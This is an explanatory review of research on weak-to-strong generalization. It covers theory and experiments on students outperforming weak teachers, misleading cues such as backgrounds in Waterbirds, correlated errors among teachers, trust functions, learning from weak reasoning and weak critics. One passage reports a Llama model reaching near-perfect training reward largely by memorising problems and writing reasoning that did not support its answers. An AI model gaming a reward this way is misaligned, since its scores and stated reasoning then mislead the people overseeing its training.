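More weak labels don't always help, even in reducing the effect of noise. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves that a student with the same features and training rule as its teacher can still beat it, without early stopping, if the number of weak labels falls within a certain range. When there are fewer labels than features, the student's solution is confined to as many dimensions as there are labels, so it can't fully copy the teacher. If there are too few labels, it can't reach the correct answer either, while too many allow it to fit the noise. If the student has more random features than the teacher, the smaller of its label count and feature count determines what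 is filtered out, and increasing the larger only reduces random error. The formula above fits this account, since it assumes that there are more labels than student features.

### A teacher that supplies a direction

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* lets the student's first layer change. The strong model is a reward model, which scores replies from a chatbot. Each prompt and reply is represented by a list x of d numbers, and the correct score is a sum over K tasks:

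r(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

The score for a task, such as politeness, depends only on how far the input x lies along that task's direction θ. The strong model's pretraining has identified an s-dimensional subspace that contains θ, but not θ's direction within it. The weak model is a small network specialised on one task, and its units already point almost exactly along that task's θ.

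To learn the direction, the strong model generates inputs that lie almost entirely in the relevant subspace, and the weak model scores them. The training procedure limits the size of each score z, replaces it with z·e^z, and turns the strong model's units slightly towards the direction that the transformed scores indicate.

Knowing the subspace helps from the first step, because a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.1 with θ in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.01 in 10,000. Transforming the scores also helps by making the pull towards θ proportional to the cosine, so the alignment grows by a steady percentage. Otherwise the pull can be proportional to the cube of the cosine, which is one millionth when the cosine is 0.01.

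The student needs on the order of s^(3/2) weak labels. For s = 100 and d = 10,000, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Any method that draws its inputs evenly from all 10,000 dimensions needs at least about 10,000 labels, and ordinary training can need d³, or a trillion. The student needs fewer labels than that 10,000 minimum as long as s is below d^(2/3), or about 464.

Ordinary training, as the paper defines it, uses correct labels on inputs from the whole space, while the student trains on inputs chosen from within the subspace. Correct labels on the student's inputs would presumably work at least as well as the teacher's, so the result doesn't show that weak labels are better. The teacher also has to be trained, which by the paper's formula can take d²s examples, or ten billion in this case, even if the teacher is given the subspace too.

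### The floor set by the weak model

The student's misalignment, measured as 1 minus the cosine, is guaranteed to fall only to about the largest of three quantities: the misalignment of the teacher's units, the error in the teacher's scores, and the share of generated inputs outside the subspace. Each of these must be at most about 0.1 when s is 100. More weak labels can't lower this limit, because they all come from the same teacher.

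The student therefore surpasses its teacher in a broader sense, by learning the taught task while keeping its knowledge of other tasks, which the specialised teacher never had. The theorem does not show that the student beats the teacher on the taught task itself. The paper proves that the strong model's units for other tasks keep their directions if those units overlap little with the target subspace and each of those tasks has enough units relative to its importance in the score.

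A simulation with 1,024 dimensions, 128-dimensional subspaces and two related tasks illustrates the difference. After 10,000 steps of weak-to-strong training, the units suited to the target task had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the target direction, and the units for the other task kept a similarity of about 1.0 with their own direction. After 20 million steps of ordinary training, the target units had not converged. Many of the other task's units had turned towards the target direction, with a similarity of about 0.8, and had largely lost their own direction.

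The proof covers only the first layer. The authors point out that then fitting the second layer to the weak labels by regularised regression would reduce the weights for all the other tasks to zero, because the labels contain no information about those tasks. The student with separate features for bill and wing length stopped using wing length for the same reason. A student can thus keep a feature intact but stop using it. The authors suggest penalising changes to the second layer, which might prevent this.

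### Learning a hard feature alongside an easy one

In one setting, a student can learn to use a feature that its teacher can't, without pretraining. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) starts from the idea that a dog's face may be easy for a network to learn and its tail hard. Each artificial image in the paper has three patches, two with features of the image's class and one with noise. Some images have only easy features, some only hard ones, and some have one of each.

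The hard feature for a class can appear as ν or −ν, and both indicate that class. The teacher is linear, so a weight that gives the right answer for ν gives the wrong one for −ν. The teacher can therefore do no better than guess on images with only hard features. The student has ReLU units, so one group of units can respond to ν and another to −ν.

The teacher correctly labels images that contain both features, because it can rely on the easy one. In those images the student sees the hard feature paired with the right label, and it can then use that feature on its own. This works because the two features occur together. In the bird example, bill length and wing length were independent, so the student could learn nothing about wings from labels based on bills.

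This requires enough images with both easy and hard features, relative to images with only hard ones. In the setting with relatively little data, halving the share of images with both quadruples the number of weak labels needed. The teacher's mistakes on the hard-only images must also be haphazard, which they are here because its guesses depend on the noise patch.

Oh and colleagues simulated a case in which 30% of images had only hard features, so that even the best linear teacher would get about 15% wrong. Their teacher's accuracy was 85.1%. The student's results depended on the number of weak labels:

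| Weak labels | What happened |
|---|---|
| 75 | The student fitted every label but did about as well as its teacher on new images |
| 2,000 | The student ended up better than its teacher |
| 20,000 | The student became almost perfect early on, then got worse with further training |

The last row is another reason to stop training early. Once the student fits most of the correct labels, those labels hardly affect its updates, but the teacher's mistakes still do and can undo what it has learned. This explanation is informal, since the authors proved the early success but not the later decline.

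They also built a more realistic test from pairs of handwritten digits that were both odd or both even. They made the digits 4 through 9 hard by dimming them to 2% of their brightness. The student did 1.4 percentage points worse than its teacher with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points better with 1,000, and 0.7 points better with 2,500. This rise and fall matches the theory, but the student's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.2 to 4 points over five runs, so the evidence is weak.

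### Is pretraining necessary?

The random-feature students and the students of Oh and colleagues beat their teachers without any pretraining, but Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call pretraining an essential prerequisite. They disagree mostly because they study different tasks. In Yao and colleagues' task, the student must find a single direction in a high-dimensional space, and the function it is learning has no linear or quadratic trend to follow. If the number of examples is proportional to the number of dimensions, a student that starts from a random direction makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels. The other students had either unlimited data or an easy feature to start from.

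Yao and colleagues model pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabelled data vary most. If that direction is close enough to the right one, training on weak labels moves the student closer, up to a limit that depends on the teacher's bias. Their proof requires the student to start within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees of the right direction, depending on which of the three functions they examined is being learned, but in simulations a start up to about 50 degrees away could work. With long training, the simulated student's error rose back towards the teacher's level.

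In both this model and *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, pretraining narrows the search and the weak model's error sets a floor on the student's error. In one, the student starts with a rough direction, while in the other it starts with only a subspace and needs the weak model's help to find the direction within it.

To test the idea on language models, Yao and colleagues took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. They trained each snapshot to judge how helpful or harmless replies were, using labels from a model of about a billion parameters. The earliest snapshots, such as the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their teacher. Later snapshots beat it, and their accuracy then levelled off with some fluctuation.

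The result is good evidence that pretraining matters for these tasks, but it doesn't test how a student's features change, because the researchers kept each snapshot's features fixed and trained only a linear classifier on top. They also found that the accuracy of linear probes on a snapshot predicted its weak-to-strong accuracy very well (R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness). This is less surprising given the fixed features, since both accuracies measure how well a linear classifier works on the same activations.

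### Where a language model may break the assumptions

Of these results, the quadratic limit applies least well to pretrained language models, because they can often do the task before they see any weak labels, and fine-tuning changes their features. The error of such a student could fall below the limit without contradicting the theorem.

The results on feature learning rest on assumptions that a language model is unlikely to meet. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, each task has its own units, inputs follow a normal distribution, and the function that turns a position along θ into a score must be symmetric about zero. A score that simply rises with politeness would violate that symmetry. The student also generates its own inputs, whereas Burns and colleagues gave their student a fixed set of questions. In a real model, tasks may share units, which would make it harder to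 change one task without affecting the others.

Early stopping also assumes that the student learns the correct answer before it learns the teacher's mistakes. This holds for the random-feature teacher because its mistakes lie mostly in patterns more complex than the target. A language model's mistakes can be simple, and students learn simple errors quickly, as Burns and colleagues found with the longest questions. If we swap the two speeds in the first table, so that the student learns the teacher's irrelevant patterns at speed 1 and the correct answer at speed 0.01, its error at time 10 rises from 0.011 to about 0.93, and it does not beat its teacher at any stopping time.

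## A teacher that relies on a misleading cue

A teacher makes simple mistakes when it relies on a cue that usually, but not always, accompanies the right answer. Waterbirds is a dataset of altered photographs designed to provoke such mistakes. In about 95% of its training photographs, waterbirds appear against water and landbirds against land. Researchers call this link between bird type and background a spurious correlation, and they call the birds on unexpected backgrounds the minority group. A classifier that uses only the background gets about 95% of the training photographs right but every minority bird wrong.

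Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, ask when a student can improve on a teacher that relies on a misleading cue. Their answer depends on the minority's share of the labelled data the teacher learns from (a) and of the unlabelled data the teacher labels for the student (b).

### A regression model with two groups

In their model, the correct answer is a weighted sum of d core features, such as aspects of the bird's shape. Separate group features indicate whether an input belongs to the majority or the minority. The teacher's inputs are the core features and the product of each core feature with several group features, so the weight it gives to bill shape can vary with the background. The student has the same core features but usually fewer products. The correct weight on every product is zero, but the teacher gives the products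 small nonzero weights because it learns from n noisy labels.

Let t be the minority's share of the test data, k the number of features the teacher has for each core feature (itself and its products), and m the squared distance between the two groups in the teacher's group features, relative to the spread within a group. In the simplest case, the student has unlimited weak labels and its group features are unrelated to the teacher's. Then

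teacher's error = c[k + (t − a)²m]

student's error = c[1 + (b − a)²m]

where c is the variance of the label noise multiplied by d/n. The first term in each bracket comes from label noise, which the student filters out of the products it lacks, much as the student in Dong and colleagues' car example filtered out mistakes about design. The second comes from the mix of groups. Errors in a fitted model's weights tend to cancel near the average of the data it was fitted to. If b equals a, they also cancel in the student's data, and the student always beats its teacher. Otherwise some of the error remains, and it grows with the square of the difference. When the two models' group features overlap, the student inherits more noise, and the best b can move away from a.

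Liu and colleagues give a = 0.4 and b = 0.1 as a case in which the student can fail. With k = 2 and m = 20, the errors in units of c are:

| Test data | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Majority only | 5.2 | 2.8 |
| Minority only | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Half of each | 2.2 | 2.8 |

They conclude from cases like the last row that even unlimited weak labels may not help. But these rows can't all describe two separate groups, because the teacher's error on an equal mixture must be 7.2, the average of 5.2 and 9.2. The formula in effect shifts every input's group feature by the same amount, instead of moving inputs from one group to the other. Their simulations match the formula, presumably because they make the same simplification. If we keep the groups separate and the student's own group features don't distinguish them, the student's error still grows with (b − a)², but it never exceeds the teacher's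 error on a balanced test.

The student can still do worse than its teacher on the majority group, even when it does far better on the minority. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, the formulas give the teacher an error of 2.2 on the majority and 18.2 on the minority, while the student's error is 4.2 on both.

The theoretical model also leaves out the most worrying kind of teacher, one that has learned to label examples by their background. Both networks can represent the correct answer exactly, and with enough correct labels, c falls to zero regardless of the minority fraction. The theory therefore describes a teacher whose random errors vary between groups.

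### Experiments with photographs

The image experiments come closer to that case. Liu and colleagues formed ten teacher–student pairs from five pretrained image networks, including ResNet-18, CLIP and DINOv2, and trained only each network's final classifier. They then varied b while keeping the teacher the same, so any change in the student's gain over its teacher comes from a change in the student's own accuracy. All test sets were balanced.

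The table shows how many pairs out of ten had a gain that changed in the predicted direction as b increased. The "balanced teacher" learned from equal numbers of majority and minority examples, and the "biased teacher" from the dataset's original mix. Counts in brackets are for accuracy on the worst group, which ImageNet-9 does not define.

| Dataset | Spurious correlation | Original minority share | Balanced teacher: gain rose | Biased teacher: gain fell |
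|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Species and background | 5% | 10 (10) | 7 (8) |
| BFFHQ | Age and gender of faces | 0.5% | 10 (9) | 8 (7) |
| BG-COCO | Cats indoors, dogs outdoors | 5% | 9 (10) | 8 (7) |
| ImageNet-9 | Object and background | 0% | 7 | 9 |

Surprisingly, the last column shows that when the teacher was biased, giving the student a more balanced set of photographs usually made the student worse, even on the group where it was already weakest. With the original mix in both datasets, students beat their biased teachers on average in all four cases.

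A simple example may explain why. Suppose the teacher labels birds purely by background. If 5% of the student's photographs show minority birds, the labels match the true species 95% of the time, so a student whose pretrained features favour the bird's shape can follow the shape and contradict few labels. If half the photographs show minority birds, the labels match the species only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the student has to use the background to fit them. Balanced photographs help only if the teacher labels the minority birds correctly, because the labels then show the student that the background is unreliable.

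### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require knowing which examples belong to which group. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, they select the examples on which the student is most confident and retrain it on the teacher's labels for those examples alone. They also replace cross-entropy, −log P, where P is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label, with generalised cross-entropy:

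(1 − P^q) / q

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For larger q, each example's gradient is its cross-entropy gradient multiplied by P^q. With q = 0.7, a label to which the student gives 90% probability keeps 93% of its gradient, while one given 1% keeps only 4%, so labels that the student considers very unlikely have little effect on its training.

The table shows the average improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training. The figures are relative, so a 10% improvement would raise accuracy from 60% to 66%.

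| Dataset | Teacher's data | Student's data | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Balanced | Original mix | +6.3% | +10.1% |
| Waterbirds | Original mix | Balanced | +7.7% | +32.2% |
| BFFHQ | Balanced | Original mix | +5.5% | +4.1% |
| BFFHQ | Original mix | Balanced | +3.1% | +3.6% |
| BG-COCO | Balanced | Original mix | +10.5% | +11.8% |
| BG-COCO | Original mix | Balanced | +4.5% | +3.7% |
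| ImageNet-9 | Balanced | Original mix | +12.2% | – |
| ImageNet-9 | Original mix | Balanced | +11.2% | – |

So the minority also improved, and on Waterbirds the worst group improved most. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. The three exceptions all had a biased teacher and included MAE as one of the two networks. On Waterbirds, the remedy also achieved a larger relative improvement than the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, by 5 to 6 percentage points for average accuracy and 3 to 4 for worst-group accuracy.

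With a biased teacher, the examples on which the student was most confident came almost entirely from the majority group, and the teacher had labelled nearly all of them correctly. Selecting them discards most of the minority examples, but the teacher had mislabelled many of those, so training without them pushes the student less towards relying on the background. Selection mattered more than the new loss in this setting. On Waterbirds, retraining on all the examples instead of the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.6 percentage points, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 2.4.

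The remedy also works with a balanced teacher, but the reason is less clear, because that teacher's labels for minority examples should be among the most useful. Liu and colleagues suggest that confident examples show all the relevant features clearly, so the student doesn't learn to depend on just one, but they don't test this separately.

The remedy also requires some knowledge of the problem. Liu and colleagues searched over several values of q and several sizes of the confident subset, and they excluded the larger subsets when the teacher was biased. They took any validation data they needed from the balanced test photographs. A developer who doesn't know about the cue will probably have neither a balanced validation set nor a reason to choose the smaller subsets.

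### When confidence entrenches the cue

Retraining on confident examples cannot by itself teach the student to rely on the bird rather than the background. If those examples are all correctly labelled majority birds, the bird and the background both predict the label perfectly, so the outcome depends on which cue the student can already use more easily. If it relies on the background, it will also be confident about minority birds that it and the teacher both misclassify, and retraining on those will strengthen the mistake.

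In *Learning from Failure*, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) deliberately used generalised cross-entropy to make a network more biased. They trained it on handwritten digits that nearly always appeared in a particular colour. Networks learn colour before shape, so they fit digits in the usual colour first, and the loss gives those examples more influence. Alongside this network, they trained a second one that concentrated on the examples the first fitted poorly. When 99.5% of the training digits had their usual colour, the second network reached 63% accuracy on digits in unusual colours, compared with 28% for ordinary training.

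This seems to contradict the advice to concentrate on confident examples, but the labels differ. Nam and colleagues had correct labels, so a digit that was hard for the biased network was usually a correctly labelled minority example. When the labels come from a biased teacher, hard examples are often mislabelled. Whether to discard or emphasise them therefore depends on whether the teacher labels the minority correctly, which a developer can't tell from the student's confidence.

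Chen, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift*, studied a related method that has no teacher. They trained a classifier on data with a misleading cue, then trained it further on unlabelled data in which the cue was unrelated to the answer, rewarding it for confident predictions.

| Task | Misleading cue | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
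| Gender of faces | Hair colour | 81% | 88% |
| Digits | Colour, matching the digit 95% of the time | 82% | 91% |
| Digits | Colour, matching the digit 97% of the time | 72% | 67% |

A slightly stronger correlation in the original data turned a large gain into a loss. To see how this can happen, suppose the classifier adds a score for shape to a score for colour, and a total further from zero means more confidence. If shape already gives most digits a large score, an unrelated colour sometimes adds to the total and sometimes subtracts from it. The subtractions lower confidence more than the additions raise it, so training reduces the weight on colour. But if the classifier hardly uses shape, it can become more confident by increasing the weight on colour. Chen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the data, the weight on the cue falls to zero if the initial classifier is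 accurate enough and doesn't rely too heavily on the cue.

### Penalising a known cue

If developers know the cue, they can penalise its use directly. In *Generalizing Trust*, Pawelczyk, Sun and colleagues (2025) tried this with language models that predicted from US census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The teacher was Pythia-14M and the student was Pythia-410M. The researchers measured unfairness as the difference between the shares of men and women whom a model classified as high earners.

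With no penalty, the student was as unfair as its teacher. Penalising the teacher for predictions that varied with sex made both models fairer, but the student was still no fairer than the teacher. It became fairer only when Pawelczyk and colleagues penalised the student too. The penalties reduced unfairness by up to 60%, or about 3 percentage points, and lowered accuracy by no more than 1.5 points. This measure of unfairness doesn't compare accuracy between groups, so even perfect predictions would score as unfair if more men than women in the data had high incomes.

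Other weaknesses did not pass to the student in the same way. On film reviews rewritten in unfamiliar styles, such as Shakespearean English, the student was more accurate than its teacher even without a penalty. When the teacher had extra training to make it robust, its accuracy reached 72% and the student's reached 75%.

### Learning which teachers to trust

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that when the data are unfamiliar, plain training often leaves the student worse than its teachers. Their method, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one's labels while it trains the student.

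They tested RAVEN on classifying images, classifying text and learning people's preferences. It outperformed alternative methods by over 30% on shifted data and matched or beat them on familiar data. The 30% is a comparison with other methods, so it doesn't measure how far the student surpassed its best teacher. RAVEN also gave higher weights to the more accurate teachers.

Favouring accurate teachers is sensible, but which teacher is favoured depends on the data used to measure accuracy. Suppose one teacher judges birds by background, and another looks at the bird and is right 90% of the time, whatever the background. If 5% of the photographs show minority birds, whose backgrounds are misleading, the first teacher scores 95% and looks better. It scores 50% on a balanced set and zero on the minority alone. A shift that makes the minority more common therefore makes the better teacher easier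 to identify, provided the method can estimate accuracy on the new data.

*Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) describes an earlier approach with specialised teachers for different parts of a task. For each example, the method uses the latest student's output as a stand-in for the correct answer to pick the most suitable teacher. It then trains the student on that teacher's labels and repeats the process. This can work if the student is already roughly right. But if the student relies on the background, the method will tend to pick teachers that do the same, so it can reinforce that cue much as confidence can.

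### What several teachers can supply

Suppose three teachers are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If all three fail on the same 20% of inputs, the vote is right 80% of the time, and reweighting the teachers can't improve on that. Anyone who has only their labels also can't detect the shared error, because the teachers agree. Teachers that rely on different cues, such as background, colour and size, fall between these two cases, because the vote fails only where at least two of the cues mislead.

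Language models' errors are far from independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. In a second collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after controlling for company.

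*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested how this affects a majority vote. Fifteen models answered 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

The paper's conclusion that voting does not help is too pessimistic. The fifteen models averaged about 75%, and the vote scored roughly ten points higher. It fell short of the best model partly because it gave equal weight to models that scored below 60%, a problem that learned weights could reduce. The 98.4% ceiling is generous, since with fifteen models and four options, at least one model will sometimes be right by luck.

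In a preliminary analysis, Goel and colleagues found that using alternatives to the transformer, such as Mamba, may not be enough to make models' mistakes more diverse. Training the teachers on different data may help more. If three teachers learned from the original Waterbirds photographs and a fourth from birds cut out of their backgrounds, the fourth would disagree with the others mainly on minority birds. A majority vote would still overrule it three to one, and a learned weighting would favour it only if there were evidence beyond the teachers' agreement, such as a few correctly labelled minority birds, that it was right.

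## Choosing when to use the weak model's judgement

Correctly labelled examples can also be used to identify which of a single teacher's labels are likely to be right, so that the student learns only from those. Other recent methods ask the weak model for a worked solution or a criticism, which can help even if its own answer would be wrong. All of these methods use correct answers at some point, and some use a great many.

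### Learning which labels to keep

*Trust Functions* trains a small network to estimate whether a teacher's answer is correct. The procedure has four steps:

1. The teacher answers questions for which the researchers have correct answers.
2. The small network, called a trust function, receives the teacher's last-layer activations at the final token of each answer and learns to predict whether the answer is right.
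3. The teacher answers new questions, and the trust function gives each answer a score between 0 and 1.
4. The student trains only on the answers with the highest scores.

The table shows percentage accuracy for six of the 21 comparisons. "Random weak labels" means plain weak-label training on the same number of examples.

| Task | Teacher → student | Teacher | Untrained student | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
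|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge | OLMo2-1B → 13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Maths (AIME) | Qwen3-1.7B → 8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Maths (MATH) | Gemma3-1B → Llama3.1-8B | 43.5 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B → 7B | 28.5 | 0 | 37.0 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B → 14B | 6.9 | 0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

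The Llama row is the most convincing. Random weak labels made the student worse than before training, while trusted labels helped it nearly as much as correct ones. In the AIME row, the trust function improved on random weak labels by only 0.6 points.

The correct answers in the first step came from a different dataset in the knowledge and maths experiments. For general knowledge, the trust function learned from about 100,000 questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and then scored answers to five other sets of multiple-choice questions. However, trust functions don't transfer between kinds of task. One trained on chess ranked a right answer to a multiple-choice question above a wrong one only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

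For chess, the correct answers came from the same collection as the student's puzzles, so a developer in that position could train the student on those answers. With OLMo2-7B, this would be the better choice if there were enough correct answers, because the student reached 52.9% with 50,000 correct labels but only 41.2% with 50,000 trusted ones.

### What "near-lossless" means

The paper calls a result near-lossless if a statistical test can't distinguish the student trained on trusted labels from one trained on correct labels. This was true in nine of the 21 comparisons. The student trained on trusted labels was significantly better in five of the others and significantly worse in seven. Even in the nine near-lossless results, the test could have missed a small loss.

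The student trained on correct labels is not quite the strong ceiling either, because it gets only as many examples as the trust function keeps. Outside chess, that number depends on how many questions the teacher answered correctly. With Qwen3-1.7B as the teacher, the trust function kept 416 of 2,749 maths problems, so the comparison student also got 416. A developer with correct labels for every problem could have trained on all 2,749. The result therefore suggests that a trusted weak label is about as useful as a correct one, but it doesn't show that nothing is lost by having a weak teacher.

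The paper's measure of recovery also starts from the untrained student's score instead of the teacher's. This matters most in chess, where the untrained models scored zero because they often failed to produce a valid move. By this measure, OLMo2-7B recovered 78% of the benefit of correct labels. Its PGR, which starts from the teacher's score, is (41.2 − 28.5) / (52.9 − 28.5) = 0.52, compared with 0.35 for random weak labels.

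Oddly, Qwen3-14B learned more chess from a teacher that solves 7% of puzzles than from correct labels, mostly because of which puzzles were chosen. When the researchers kept the trusted puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the correct ones, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as with the teacher's moves. It scored 39.9% when trained on correct moves for randomly chosen puzzles. The trusted puzzles tended to be easier, but that can't be the whole reason, because random weak labels with the same mix of difficulty gave only 35.9%.

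A trust function can help the student avoid examples affected by the teacher's blind spots. It doesn't fill those blind spots, and it helps only if the teacher's activations contain some sign of the error. Suppose a teacher classifies birds by their background and its activations contain nothing else. The trust function then receives the same input for a waterbird on water and a landbird on water, so it must give the same score to the teacher's correct label for the first and its wrong label for the second.

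### Training on a weak model's reasoning

A worked solution contains reasoning steps as well as a final answer. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) had small models write worked solutions to MATH problems, then trained larger models to imitate them word by word. They compared the results with those of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts each problem several times and training makes the attempts with correct answers more likely.

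The table shows accuracy on a test set of MATH problems for their 7-billion-parameter student, Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Untrained student | Trained on all solutions | Trained on solutions with correct answers | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.2% | 60.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 59.0% | 60.2% | 71.2% | 79.0% | 80.2% |

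The paper's headline figure, that weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gains of reinforcement learning, comes from the second row: (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 0.94. Reaching it requires removing incorrect solutions, which takes the correct answer to every training problem. Without that filter, the figure is 58%. The teachers had also been trained by reinforcement learning with correct answers, so the method saves computation more than labels. Training the student this way took about a twenty-fifth of the time reinforcement learning took.

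The first row shows that scores of this kind can mislead. When trained on all of the 0.5B teacher's solutions, the student "recovered" 41% of the gap because it ended up far more accurate than its teacher, but its accuracy was eight points lower than before training.

The teacher's solutions did not have to be correct to be useful. When Yuan and colleagues trained the student only on the 1.5B teacher's failed solutions, it reached 70.2%, nearly as high as when they used all of the teacher's solutions. A 32B teacher trained without reinforcement learning was more accurate than the 1.5B one on a set of competition problems, yet its solutions brought the student only to 67.2% on MATH. The student seems to learn mainly the habit of working through a problem at length. In one example, the student kept the structure of the teacher's solution and corrected the arithmetic.

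This method relies heavily on what the student already knows, because the failed solutions can't have given it the right answers. A blind spot in the teacher does little harm if the student imitates the teacher's way of working but uses its own knowledge of mathematics.

### How much the student has to know already

If this explanation is right, the same training should fail when the student lacks the relevant knowledge. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from reinforcement learning in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They weakened the supervision in three ways: using as few as eight training problems, making some reference answers wrong, and rewarding the model according to its own outputs without reference answers.

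Qwen models coped with all three in maths and science, which their pretraining had covered well. Llama models did not, and Qwen models also failed to cope on puzzles about graphs, which are rare in pretraining text. When trained on eight maths problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gained 29.7 points on a standard maths test before its training reward levelled off, while Llama3.2-3B-Instruct gained 10.8. The Llama model reached a near-perfect reward much sooner, largely by memorising the problems, and often wrote reasoning that did not support its answer.

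Qwen and Llama differ in many ways besides their knowledge of maths, but Rahman and colleagues also gave a Llama model that had failed more training. After they pretrained it further on maths and fine-tuned it on explicit reasoning, it generalised under all three kinds of weak supervision. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not work.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the student that achieved the 94% figure, belongs to a family pretrained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, so it is an unusually favourable case for elicitation. A correct final answer is also an imperfect filter, because it lets through solutions whose steps don't justify the answer.

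### The weak model as a critic

A person who can't solve a problem may still notice that a solution skips a case. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) use a weak model in this role. The strong model answers a question, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model writes a new answer after reading the criticism. The criticism need not contain the solution and can be as general as a suggestion to check a boundary case.

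They first tried this without any training. In the table, "one attempt" is the share of questions the strong model got right with a single answer, and "16 attempts" is the share for which at least one of its 16 answers was right.

| Test | Strong model | Critic | One attempt: alone | One attempt: with critic | 16 attempts: alone | 16 attempts: with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Phi-4-14B | Phi-4-mini | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
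| IFEval (following instructions) | Phi-4-14B | Phi-4-mini | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (maths) | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The single-attempt gains are small except on IFEval. On AIME, the 3.3-point gain is two problems out of 60. The gains over 16 attempts on GPQA are hard to interpret, since its questions have four options and 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. Anything that makes the strong model's answers more varied would raise its 16-attempt score.

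The critic's contribution is also uncertain because the strong model gets a second try at each question. Jin and colleagues don't report what happens if the strong model revises its answer without criticism, or criticises itself. They did test deliberately bad criticism, chosen where possible from cases where the criticism had turned a right answer into a wrong one. On IFEval the strong model still reached 88.0% over 16 attempts, keeping roughly four fifths of the improvement, so most of the benefit there may come from trying again. On GPQA bad criticism removed the whole improvement, so what the critic wrote evidently mattered more.

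To make the benefit permanent, Jin and colleagues trained the strong model to answer as if it had received the criticism. In each round of training:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each question, and the weak model criticises each one.
2. The strong model revises each answer using the criticism.
3. The researchers keep a criticism only if the revised answer is correct and the criticism is relevant and useful.
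4. They record the next-token probabilities that the strong model gives along its original answer with the criticism in its prompt, and train it to give the same probabilities without the criticism.

The next round starts with fresh answers, so the criticism applies to the mistakes that the model makes at that point.

On IFEval, average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7%. On 121 science questions from GPQA, with Qwen3-4B as the student and Qwen3-1.7B as the critic, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. Choosing the best round requires correct answers to the test questions. Jin and colleagues report neither plain weak-label training nor a strong ceiling for these experiments, so we can't calculate a PGR or tell whether the weak model is more useful for criticism than for labels.

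The third step is harder to reconcile with the paper's aim of supervising models on tasks where nobody has reliable labels, because it uses the correct answer to every training question. It also does not require the original answer to have been wrong, so a criticism can pass the filter when the strong model would have answered correctly without it.

Even so, criticism is the only form of supervision here that might help a student use knowledge that lies in its teacher's blind spot. A weak model with no feature for wing length could still write "you have considered only one measurement", and a student that represents wing length could act on this using knowledge that is entirely its own. Nobody has tested whether weak critics do this in practice, since nobody has sorted their criticisms by what the critic can represent.

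### Letting the student correct the labels

Developers can also use the student's knowledge to repair the weak labels before training on them. Somerstep and colleagues proposed an early version in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). They showed the strong model some weakly labelled examples in its prompt, had it write improved labels, and then trained it on those. The timing of the repair may matter. EleutherAI and Zhou and colleagues found no consistent benefit from having students relabel data after training on weak labels, perhaps because the students had already learned their teachers' mistakes.

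Several of the methods found by the AI agents of Wen and colleagues, which raised the PGR on judging chat responses from 0.23 to 0.97, develop the same idea. Three of them use the student's knowledge in different ways:

| Method | What it takes from the student | What it takes from the teacher | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth direction | A direction in its activations that separates better from worse responses, found without labels | Which end of the direction means "better", and labels for a first round of training | 0.93 |
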